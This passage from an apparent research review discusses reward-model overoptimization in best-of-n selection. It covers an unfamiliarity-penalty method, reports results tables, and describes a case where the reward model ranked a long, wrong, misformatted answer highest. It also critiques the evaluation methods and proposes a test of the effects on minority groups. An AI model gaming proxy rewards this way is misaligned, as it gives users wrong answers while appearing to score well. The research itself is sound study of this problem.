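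In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize individual answers for being unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unusual, so the method lowers its score. They trained the network only on grade-school math and tested it on harder math and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at n = 512, with the best result for any n in parentheses.

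| Selection rule | Grade-school math | Harder math | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Penalty only | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |
| Both | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |

On grade-school math, maximizing would have recovered most of the gain without the penalty if the best n had been known. On the two harder sets, the reward model was so misleading that ignoring it and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. In one case, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong, and not in the required format. The penalty moved that answer to 996th.

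Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety and alignment tasks, but it may be riskier where people's needs differ. A correct solution to a math problem often looks like other correct solutions, while the answer a small group needs may look unusual because few people need it.

### What the tests leave out

None of the main results relies on people judging the final answers. Most use another model as the judge, which may share the proxy's mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues also used a separate language model, PaLM 2, because their larger reward model was trained on the same data as the smaller ones. The reasoning tests avoid this problem by checking whether answers are correct, but math problems don't involve disagreement about what people want.

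Several results also depend on settings that the researchers chose using the test itself. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* used test prompts to find its harmlessness threshold. Barla and colleagues reported each method at the training stage where it scored best on the evaluation prompts. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* used the best penalty strength for its own method but a fixed n for best-of-n. These results show what a well-tuned method can do, which may be more than a developer would get on a new problem. The largest language model trained in any of these experiments had 34 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to today's leading models.

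None of these experiments compares maximizing with satisficing or pessimistic rules on both overoptimization and outcomes for minorities, and their main results are not broken down by group. The groupwise experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues and by Brodkey and colleagues measured who benefited, but they compared training methods rather than weaker and stronger selection on a proxy.

Researchers could directly test whether a rule that protects the population's average score also protects the minority's. They could train reward models on comparisons from a majority and a minority, holding back separate human judgments from each group as the true scores, then increase n under each rule and record both averages.
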